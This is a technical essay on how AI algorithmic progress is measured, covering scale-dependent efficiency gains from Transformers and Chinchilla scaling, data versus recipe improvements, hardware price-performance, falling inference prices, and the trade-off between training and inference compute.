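Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the compute budget for 2023. At that scale, they estimate efficiency gains of 352× from the move from LSTMs to Transformers with Kaplan's proportions, 3.7× from the move to Chinchilla's proportions, and 2.6× from everything that doesn't depend on scale. The product is about 3,360×, or 2.1× per year from 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total gain. The remaining factor of 6.5 needed to reach 22,000× could come from data, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents.

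Earlier versions of the paper gave larger totals. The first was above 20,000×, extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2025, at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, according to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the paper. That total seemed to match Ho and colleagues' estimate almost exactly, but their estimate stops in 2023. For 2012 to 2023, the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gives 6,930×.

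The further drop to 3,360× must come from changes in the measurements or fits, since the period is the same, and small changes would be enough. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger than they measured, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. By the same arithmetic, changing the gap by less than a tenth would halve or double the total.

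Because the lines aren't parallel, the gain also changes with the direction of the comparison. Starting from a Transformer's compute F, instead of an LSTM's as in the table above, gives

gain = (A/B)^(1/α) × F^(β/α − 1)

For the 2017-style Transformer at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, this comes to about 1,400×, close to the published 1,309× for the two scale-dependent changes together. An LSTM trained with the same compute would give only about 230×.

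The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, and the largest models used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this heroic and notes that the scale dependence might itself change with scale. The result may also depend on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published little about scaling LSTMs. Better settings at each size might give the LSTM a steeper line and shrink the gap.

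The paper's power laws fit the measured points closely, and the Transformer's exponent agrees with earlier work on similar data. A two-layer LSTM scaled worse than the one-layer version, so the baseline wasn't unusually weak. There is good reason to believe that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The figure of 3,360× is much less certain, and I would not trust its second digit, or perhaps even its first.

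### A rate that depends on the reference

When gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same recipe but more compute. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary (dense) Transformers stays at 2×, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

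The 63% follows from the last formula. With the fitted exponents, the gain over an LSTM grows as F^0.39, so when compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the gain grows by a factor of 3.5^0.39 ≈ 1.63 a year, even though the developer invents nothing after the first year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) uses a similar example to explain the fast rates in Ho and colleagues' regression. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, and nobody improves the Transformer in between. A method that attributes all efficiency gains to the passage of time would still find an extra tenfold gain, or about 1.4× per year.

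The rate of exactly zero assumes a constant 2× gain from mixture-of-experts models, a figure that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature and that is probably too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One found 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the LessWrong copy of the group's summary, says many comparisons underestimate the gain because researchers often train mixture-of-experts and dense models with the same amount of text per active parameter. Mixture-of-experts models need more to make the best use of their compute. The commenter cites a study that avoided this problem, and reads its results as gains of 3× when one in eight of the expert parameters is active and 6× when one in 32 is.

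### Other tests of scale dependence

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide advances into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even hurt them. They tested several of each in small copies of GPT-2. The copies had about 165 million parameters, according to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by a team member.

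Three compute-independent methods (layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention) gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. FlashAttention mainly saves time rather than operations, so some of this gain may not be a saving in FLOP. The compute-dependent methods made smaller models worse, but as size increased, models using them performed about as well as the baseline. This fits the theory, but doesn't yet show that these methods improve performance.

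Sanderson and colleagues rely on published results for the large gains. They estimate the Transformer's gain at 20–50×, based on translation models. The best earlier single system needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, against 3.3 × 10¹⁸ for the base Transformer, a ratio of 23. An ensemble needed 1.2 × 10²¹, against 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for the larger Transformer, a ratio of 52. Ensembles are inefficient baselines, and two ratios from different comparisons can't show how quickly the gain grows. The study therefore supports Gundlach and colleagues on which kind of advance matters most, but it doesn't independently check their exponents.

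*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that model growth, in which a network gets larger during training, also improves the scaling exponent when combined with another change to the architecture, so the advantage over plain Transformers increases with compute. The researchers fitted a separate training recipe for each architecture, which reduces the risk that poor settings explain the difference. The paper also cites Kaplan and colleagues' finding that Transformers scale better than LSTMs because they make better use of long contexts. Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, so their experiment might understate the Transformer's advantage.

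### Better text or better models

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so they couldn't measure the effect of better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, though he writes from experience and offers little detailed evidence. Ho finds the argument persuasive partly because of the money involved; Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

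An experiment from September 2026 compared the two directly. The researchers took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using combinations of them. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections run from OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users linked to) to UltraFineWeb (a much larger collection filtered by trained classifiers). Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so the researchers compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

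At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newer recipe a 3.7-fold gain. Over six years, these gains are equivalent to 1.51× per year for the text and 1.24× per year for the recipe.

Multiplying the two gains gives 44×, but going from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 gave only about 15× in total, or 1.57× per year. The researchers nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the text explains 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations. That result is for benchmark points at a single amount of compute, with one training run per combination, and gains that add up in points need not multiply in compute.

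Some results were odd. The 2022 recipe, GPT-NeoX, did worse than GPT-2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a collection called the Pile did much worse than OpenWebText. The Pile contains many patents, research papers and legal opinions, which may not help much with these benchmarks. Different benchmarks could change the ranking of the collections, and therefore the 12.0× figure.

The researchers also doubt that the ratio holds for large models. A small network has little capacity, so careful filtering helps it a lot, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The experiments could also understate the value of recipes, because much of the work on them went into keeping large runs stable and within memory limits, which hardly matters at 10¹⁹ FLOP. All the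 models shared one tokenizer and one context length, so the experiments don't measure improvements in those.

Gundlach credits better text alone with only a 2–4× saving in the attempts to reproduce GPT-2, and thinks the gain comes more from how developers use the data than from the data itself. With a larger collection, less repetition and the right amount of text for the model's size, OpenAI might have trained GPT-2 far more efficiently on text of the same quality. The total saving was also smaller for the largest GPT-2 (3–4×) than for the smallest (around 10×).

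Repetition probably can't explain the 12.0×, however, because a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter uses about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion. The choice of test is a more likely explanation, since text selected for educational value may prepare a model for multiple-choice questions more than it improves its predictions of ordinary text. Gundlach is more willing to credit data for gains on specialized benchmarks such as FrontierMath.

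Byrnes separates improvements to the core learning method from data, longer contexts, hardware-specific optimization and new abilities such as reasoning. He thinks core improvements other than the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction have produced perhaps a 10× efficiency gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, which matches GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning methods, 2.5× from optimization and 8× from data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so the check shows only that his account is possible.

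One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations, while recent Chinese models use dozens of others, including Muon, which the commenter estimates gives about a 2× gain. Gundlach replied that the paper covers only 2012 to 2023. The same commenter argued that methods had improved because Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matches two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag with about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes thought the training text could explain this equally well, since Gopher's included about 20 times as much text from books. Telling the two explanations apart would require an experiment that swaps the training text.

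### How developers test a change

Developers can't afford to try each idea at full size before a large training run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose the recipe for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters. The company used a "scaling ladder" of smaller models with between about 300 million and 6 billion active parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter.

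1. Train the current recipe at each size and fit a scaling law, L = a × C^b + c, where b is negative.
2. Train the models again with one change to the recipe, data or number format.
3. Use the scaling law to find how much compute the current recipe would need to match each new loss.
4. Divide by the compute actually used.

The result is the compute-equivalent gain under another name:

compute efficiency = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

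Reflection AI treats differences of 5% or less as noise. It accepts a change only if the gain is reliable across model sizes and the change doesn't harm stability or later performance. From time to time it trains the next larger model with many accepted changes combined, which shows whether the changes interfere with each other.

The ladder also controls for repeated text. Beam's training run reads its code collection 2.3 times on average, but a small model with a shorter run would see most of the code only once. A test on the small model would then favour strict filtering, because the short run wouldn't exhaust even the smaller collection that remains. Reflection AI therefore shrinks the available text in proportion to each run, so that small models repeat it as often as Beam does.

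With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so going from the largest test model to Beam increased compute about 15-fold. The extrapolation in Gundlach and colleagues' paper is roughly 100,000-fold. Beam's loss matched the prediction. Reflection AI also found little useful signal in models below 0.5 billion active parameters, a threshold over 100 times the size of the models in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is large enough to see in tiny models, but Reflection AI's finding is a reason to be cautious about the smaller gains in the first table.

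### Progress without more compute

Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster without additional hardware. Past efficiency progress is a main input to forecasts of such an explosion. If much of that progress came from using known methods at larger scales, it is weaker evidence of what research can do alone. Ho notes that the usual forecasting models attribute all of this progress to research, and so overestimate how much progress additional research would produce.

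Forethought illustrates the difference with figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. The halving time is about 7 months when compute grows at its historical rate and about 13 months when compute is fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. In the fixed-compute case, most of the remaining progress comes from the switch to the Transformer.

But a scale-dependent method can still give a large gain when compute is fixed. The fitted curves imply that a developer with 10²² FLOP who knew only LSTMs would gain about 340× in compute efficiency at once by switching to a Transformer. An explosion would need more discoveries of this kind, and two in eleven years are too few to estimate how often they occur. One LessWrong commenter expected software progress to fizzle without more hardware, because everything except these two discoveries had contributed so little. Another thought that nobody could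 know what a third would bring.

Josephson expects compute to limit the search for new methods too, since the best ones may look useless in small tests. Tom Davidson, who helped devise the compute-equivalent gain, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organizations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that an experiment considered small at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s. In the two historical cases, the Transformer's advantage was already about 7× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, but the Chinchilla correction was worth at most 1.2× between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP and would have been easy to miss in small experiments.

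Better data, such as text or training tasks, might also get around the limit by improving a model without a larger run. Ho considers this possible but doesn't know how far it could go. On balance, he finds an explosion less likely than he did before, though his higher estimate of the overall rate of progress, 10× instead of 3× per year, would on its own make one more likely.

Forethought concludes that a cap on training compute would be more effective than a steady 3× annual efficiency gain implies, and that restrictions on research would be less necessary. Letting training runs grow while trying to suppress new methods would probably fail, since larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. Both conclusions assume that the pattern extends to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which has driven much of the recent improvement in AI. Forethought thinks it probably does,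 because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward success, but no one has measured how the gain from this reinforcement learning changes with compute.

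## Prices, hardware and inference compute

A fall in the operations needed to train a model doesn't translate directly into a lower bill. The bill also depends on how many operations a dollar buys and how busy the developer keeps the chips:

cost = F / (p × u)

The cost of a run in dollars is F/(pu), where F is the number of operations the run needs, p is the number of operations a dollar buys at a chip's peak speed, and u is the share of that speed the run achieves. For a rented chip, p is the peak speed in operations per second times 3,600, divided by the hourly price. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at $3.44 an hour a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations. A run of 10²⁴ operations that achieves 40% of peak speed would cost about $2.4 million.

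Better methods and data lower F. New chips raise p. Lower numerical precision also raises p, because most AI chips run roughly twice as fast when each number takes half as many bits. Better software mostly raises u by reducing the time chips spend waiting for data. The profit margins of the chip maker and the cloud company reduce p, and a company that sells access to a finished model adds its own margin to the cost.

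The factors multiply, so their yearly rates do too. If the number of operations needed to reach a given performance falls 3× per year and the number a dollar buys rises 1.5× per year, the cost of reaching that performance falls 4.5× per year, or tenfold in about a year and a half.

### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI estimates that hardware price-performance, the operations a dollar buys, has grown by about 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%), which doubles it every 1.7 years. The estimate divides the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers spent on them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave the same rate in November. It also puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at 5× per year and the growth in their cost at 3.5×. Together these imply that compute per dollar grows 1.43× per year, close to the 49% estimated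 from chip sales.

Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Using the 49% average growth rate to correct a single year of price data could therefore produce a large error.

The 49% also leaves out the gain from lower precision. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the number format, so a chip gets the same rating for 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second as for 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may get up to twice the speed on top of the trend. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also omits this gain, because it compares all chips at 32-bit precision.

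A chip's measured performance per dollar depends on whether its price includes the seller's profit margin. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, while Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times. But Epoch AI uses Nvidia's selling price, which includes a high profit margin, and for Google's chip uses only what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Someone renting the Google chip would see a smaller advantage.

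### Reproducing GPT-2

GPT-2 is a useful test of the formula because people have paid to train it, or an equally good model, at several dates. In 2019, OpenAI trained it on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week. At $8 per device per hour, that comes to about $43,000, and some estimates go up to $50,000. In 2024, Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 for $672, a 64- to 74-fold drop in cost over five years.

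Gundlach attributes about 10× of this to cheaper hardware and 3× to fewer operations. Dividing $50,000 by both factors gives $1,667, which is still 2.5 times what Karpathy paid. Starting from $43,000 instead gives 2.1 times. In the formula, this remaining factor is a rise in u.

The hardware factor comes from two peak speeds. Gundlach takes 420 trillion operations a second at $8 an hour for the TPU, and 1,979 trillion at $3.44 an hour for the H100, which makes the H100 about 11 times cheaper per operation. However, 1,979 trillion appears to be the H100's speed with sparsity, a feature that skips half of the multiplications when enough of a network's parameters are zero. Ordinary training doesn't use it. Epoch AI's price and performance figures imply an H100 speed of about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, half of Gundlach's number. The correction changes the split considerably:

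| Factor in the fall from 2019 to 2024 | With Gundlach's H100 speed | With the speed for ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 10× | 5.5× |
| Fewer operations | 3× | 3× |
| Remainder | 2.1–2.5× | 3.9–4.5× |

We can check this by calculating u directly. At $3.44 an hour, $672 buys 195 hours on an H100. Karpathy's model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on nearly 30 billion tokens, so by the usual formula its training took about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is 39% of what an H100 could do in 195 hours at the ordinary speed, but only 19% at the speed with sparsity. Training runs typically achieve 30–50%, and Karpathy's code was highly optimized, so the ordinary speed is far more plausible. For OpenAI's run, the same calculation gives about 11% if GPT-2 was trained on 100 billion tokens.

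The weakest part of the calculation is the assumed number of passes GPT-2 made through its training text. OpenAI never published the number, and other researchers have given figures of 12, 20 and 100. Gundlach uses 10. He rejects 20 because the remainder would then fall below 1, which would mean that developers had got worse at using their chips. With the corrected hardware factor, 20 passes would leave a remainder of 1.7× to 1.9×, so this reason for rejecting 20 no longer applies.

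Willison quotes Karpathy as saying that by January 2026 he could train a model that beat GPT-2 for about $73, using eight H100s for 3.04 hours. The target was an average over 22 tests, slightly different from the 2024 target of HellaSwag alone. Chip-hours fell eightfold from 2024, while the hourly rental price of an H100 fell only from $3.44 to about $3, so nearly all of the saving since then came from fewer operations and better use of the chips.

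### The price of running a benchmark

Users pay for every answer a model gives, whereas training is a one-time cost. To measure how fast answers are getting cheaper, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark once. It multiplies the tokens each model read and wrote, including its reasoning, by the price per token. Long reasoning therefore raises a model's measured cost, even if each token is cheap.

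The token counts come from Epoch AI's own tests. The prices are the cheapest provider's on each date, taken from copies of Artificial Analysis's website archived between April 2024 and November 2025. Gundlach and colleagues added a new data point when a model's price fell. They left out price rises, which usually happened because a cheap provider had stopped offering an old model. They had 138 prices from 93 models for GPQA Diamond, the science test, but only 21 prices from 19 models for SWE-bench Verified.

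Their main analysis keeps only the price–performance frontier. It drops any model if an earlier one had both a better score and a lower price. They then fit

ln(price) = constant + β × log-odds of the score + γ × year

The coefficient γ is negative, and the price of a given score falls by a factor of exp(−γ) each year. These are the results, with 90% intervals:

| Benchmark | Frontier, all models | Frontier, open-weight only | All models, no filter | Open-weight, no filter |
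|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.8× (2.1–6.8) | 1.2× (0.6–2.4) |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 7.0× (3.7–13.2) | 2.7× (1.4–5.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32) | too few models | 1.6× (0.4–6.9) | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the first column as a fall of 5× to 10× per year. The SWE-bench Verified result is consistent with no fall.

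Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If so, its price is a better guide to technical progress. Gundlach and colleagues therefore take the open-weight frontier and divide out the improvement in hardware, which leaves a gain of about 3× per year. Their hardware adjustment is slightly too large. Their source reports that performance per dollar rises by about 30% a year, so they should have divided by 1.3, but they treated it as a 30% fall in price and divided by 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

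The mistake makes little difference to the result. Dividing by 1.3 gives 3.5× per year for GPQA Diamond and 3.6× for mathematics, and dividing by Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 gives 3.1× for both.

By the cost formula, the 3× left after dividing out hardware includes better software for serving models, lower precision and any remaining change in margins, as well as any reduction in operations. Gundlach and colleagues call all of it algorithmic progress, which they define as a reduction in operations. As support, they cite an energy study that found a 3.1× gain between 2023 and 2025 after adjusting for hardware. If that is the total for two years, the gain is only about 1.8× per year.

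The result also depends on the frontier filter, so the 3× describes the best offers on the market rather than the typical one. Without the filter, the rate for all models is nearly half as high, and for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond it is 1.2×, which hardware alone could explain. Gundlach and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that a sensible buyer picks the cheapest model that is good enough. They add that developers optimize many models for speed or for other tasks, so a high price on one benchmark needn't mean a lack of progress.

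They compare closed models with open ones to estimate the effect of competition. Dividing the first column of the table by the second gives a rough version of this comparison, about 1.2× per year for GPQA Diamond and 2.5× for mathematics. The intervals overlap so much that the difference between open and closed models might be due to chance.

### Faster falls at the top

Prices have fallen at very different rates at different levels of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond score, prices in the highest band fell 31× per year and those in the lowest only 1.7×. They suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have helped more at the high end. Timing may also explain part of the difference, because prices can fall a long way soon after the first, expensive model reaches a new level.

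In November 2025, open-weight models made up most of the cheap and middle parts of the frontier, while the models with the fewest errors were mostly closed. Among the open-weight models, dense ones were the cheapest at low accuracy but stopped improving at an error rate of about 40%. Mixture-of-experts models were the cheapest at lower error rates. They may do worse at the low end because splitting up a small model leaves each expert too small to be useful. The mixture-of-experts models were also newer, so their advantage may come partly from other improvements.

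### Prices per token

An earlier Epoch AI study found that prices fell much faster, by between 9× and 900× per year, with a median of 50×. It used six benchmarks and a range of target scores, each of which was a record when a model first reached it. For each target with at least four successive record-low prices, Epoch AI fitted a line through those prices, much as Scher did with training compute.

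The price of GPT-4-level performance on GPQA Diamond fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, with GPT-4 itself, to $0.12 in December 2024, with Microsoft's Phi 4. That is a 310-fold drop in 21 months, or about 27× per year. The fitted line is steeper, at 40× per year, because it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the gap between their rates and Epoch AI's. They count all the tokens a model uses, their data start a year later and so miss a possible early burst, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Epoch AI's checks cast doubt on the first two. Epoch AI had left reasoning models out of its study because their long answers make a price per token misleading. For the remaining models, the cost of a whole test fell about as fast as the price per token. The largest difference in six comparisons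 was 200× versus 400× per year.

Excluding data from before January 2024 raised Epoch AI's median rate of price decline from 50× to 200× per year, so the early period was not unusually fast. Prices might have fallen more slowly later in 2025, a period that only Gundlach and colleagues' data cover, but neither study tests this directly.

The choice of targets probably explains more of the difference. Epoch AI selects performance levels that were records when a model first reached them, then tracks the cheapest model that reaches each one. Gundlach and colleagues fit one rate to all levels, including low ones where prices had already fallen. Their rate for the highest band, 31× per year, is well within Epoch AI's range. The number of models also matters, because one promotional offer or lucky score can easily change the slope of a line fitted to four or five record-low prices.

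### Cheaper answers and bigger bills

Although a given level of performance gets cheaper over time, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the most capable models on these benchmarks rises 3× to 18× per year, as models get bigger and reason for longer. As an extreme case, they cite OpenAI's o3, which at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per task on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

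Some of the apparent progress in scores comes from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, models on the price–performance frontier improved by 1.30 a year in log-odds, but only by 0.68 at a constant price. The difference was smaller in mathematics (2.6 overall and 2.2 at a constant price) and on SWE-bench Verified (1.1 and 0.89). Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning raised scores on these two tests without directly making each answer more expensive.

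Toby Ord has argued that reasoning models add a lasting cost to every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that this cost can be significant at first but disputes that it lasts. One of Ord's analyses compared the running costs of models that were the best available at their release, so it left out cheaper models that later matched their performance, often by learning from their reasoning. Users who always want the best model can pay more each year even as last year's best performance becomes much cheaper.

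### A frontier with two budgets

More inference compute can also substitute for more training compute. Two models may get the same score because one had a larger training run and the other uses more compute on each question. A frontier that counts only training compute then makes the second model look more efficient than it is.

Suppose two invented models have the same score. Model A used a tenth of model B's training compute, but needs 15 times as much compute for each answer:

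| Model (invented) | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per answer (FLOP) | Total for 1 billion answers | Total for 100 billion answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| B | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |

A is more economical up to about 6.4 billion answers, and B is more economical beyond that. If B came out first and A a year later, a curve of training compute would show efficiency improving 10× per year, while a curve of inference compute would show no progress.

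To account for both training and inference compute, we can put a model on the frontier unless another model scores at least as well, uses no more of either kind of compute, and is strictly better on at least one of these three measures. The compute needed for a given score is then a curve of possible combinations of training and inference compute, and progress moves the whole curve towards less compute. To state a rate of progress, we have to hold one kind of compute fixed and measure how fast the other falls.

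Most studies of released models don't count both training and inference compute. Scher, for example, used scores at the highest reasoning effort but counted only training compute. Price studies leave out training. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B after a similar amount of training compute, but it has about a ninth as many parameters and so needs roughly a ninth as much compute per token. A price study would show a large gain between these two models, while a curve of training compute would show almost none.

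### The trade in a board game

The cleanest measurement of the trade between training and inference compute comes from Hex, a board game much simpler than language, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. A bigger network or a longer training run uses more training compute, and a bigger search uses more inference compute.

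Jones saved copies of the networks at different stages of training and had them play while searching between 1 and 512 positions. He rated them with Elo, the system used for chess players, and fixed the scale with a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times the training compute made up for using about 15 times less compute during play. This trade-off held until the program was hardly searching.

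Jones's Hex experiments avoid nearly all the problems of comparing language models. Every network used the same method, Jones knew both the training and the inference compute, and no network could have memorized the test. But extra search helped a given network less and less, and eventually not at all, so no amount of search would make a very weak network play perfectly. Results from one game on a small board also don't establish the exchange rate between training and inference compute for mathematics or programming.

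Jones had expected compute during play to be much less effective than training compute, and was surprised that one could replace the other at such an even rate. His explanation is that training has to prepare a network for every position it might meet, while a search only has to deal with the position on the board.

### What reasoning was worth

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely used language model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates the compute-equivalent gain from this change. The gain is how much more training compute GPT-4o, which o1 was probably built from, would have needed to match o1.

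They fitted an S-shaped curve of score against training compute to OpenAI's non-reasoning models. They then estimated the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's training compute. On GPQA Diamond, the ratio was about 9×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute of the original training run. Other pairs of models and two mathematics tests gave broadly similar results, with a central estimate of about 10×. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×.

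Ho and Berg also used the Claude models to separate the effect of better training from that of longer thinking. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added, and compared the newer model with and without its extended thinking mode. Training and thinking contributed about equally. Because the two effects multiply, a total of 10× would mean roughly 3.2× from each.

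Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and even without it the model wrote two to three times as many as its predecessor. In Hex, 10 to 20 times as much search would replace about 7 to 13 times the training compute, compared with 3.2 times for thinking in early reasoning models. These rough figures suggest that thinking longer was a poorer substitute for training in those models than search was in Hex.

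Ho and Berg acknowledge several weaknesses in their estimate. They had few data points and had to guess which models belonged together, and leaked questions may have affected the scores. Their curve also ignores improvements in ordinary training. OpenAI's later models had better methods as well as more compute, so the curve overstates the effect of compute and probably understates how much GPT-4o would have needed. For large gains, the comparison is with a training run that is impossible because not enough text exists.

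The 10× figure also doesn't apply to every task. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks studied, including GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken. Gains were largest in mathematics, where a program can easily check answers during training. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks with easily checked answers, so an average over them probably makes reasoning look more useful than it is in general.

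### Plotting cost against score

One practical answer is to publish the cost of each result along with its score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task on a set of interactive puzzle games that come without stated rules or goals. Lines connect results from the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, and they typically flatten as effort increases.

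On a plot of score against cost, a developer can move up a model's line by spending more on each task. If a new model's line lies above the old one's at the same cost, the improvement came from something else, such as better training, better hardware or lower prices. The plot doesn't include training compute, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from a bigger training run.

The leaderboard also includes entries to a contest with a fixed budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. Because the budget is fixed, progress appears as higher scores. In the contest for the previous set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The budget covers only solving the puzzles, and entrants may have used far more compute to prepare.

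Cost and score still depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard set-up, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's own interface (EconoTimes, 2026). In July, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tripled its score after OpenAI enabled two settings, one that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning and one that condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) also describes a gain in efficiency.

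In both cases the training compute stayed the same. A fixed-performance curve with a 90% target would exclude GPT-6 Astra with one set-up and include it with the other.
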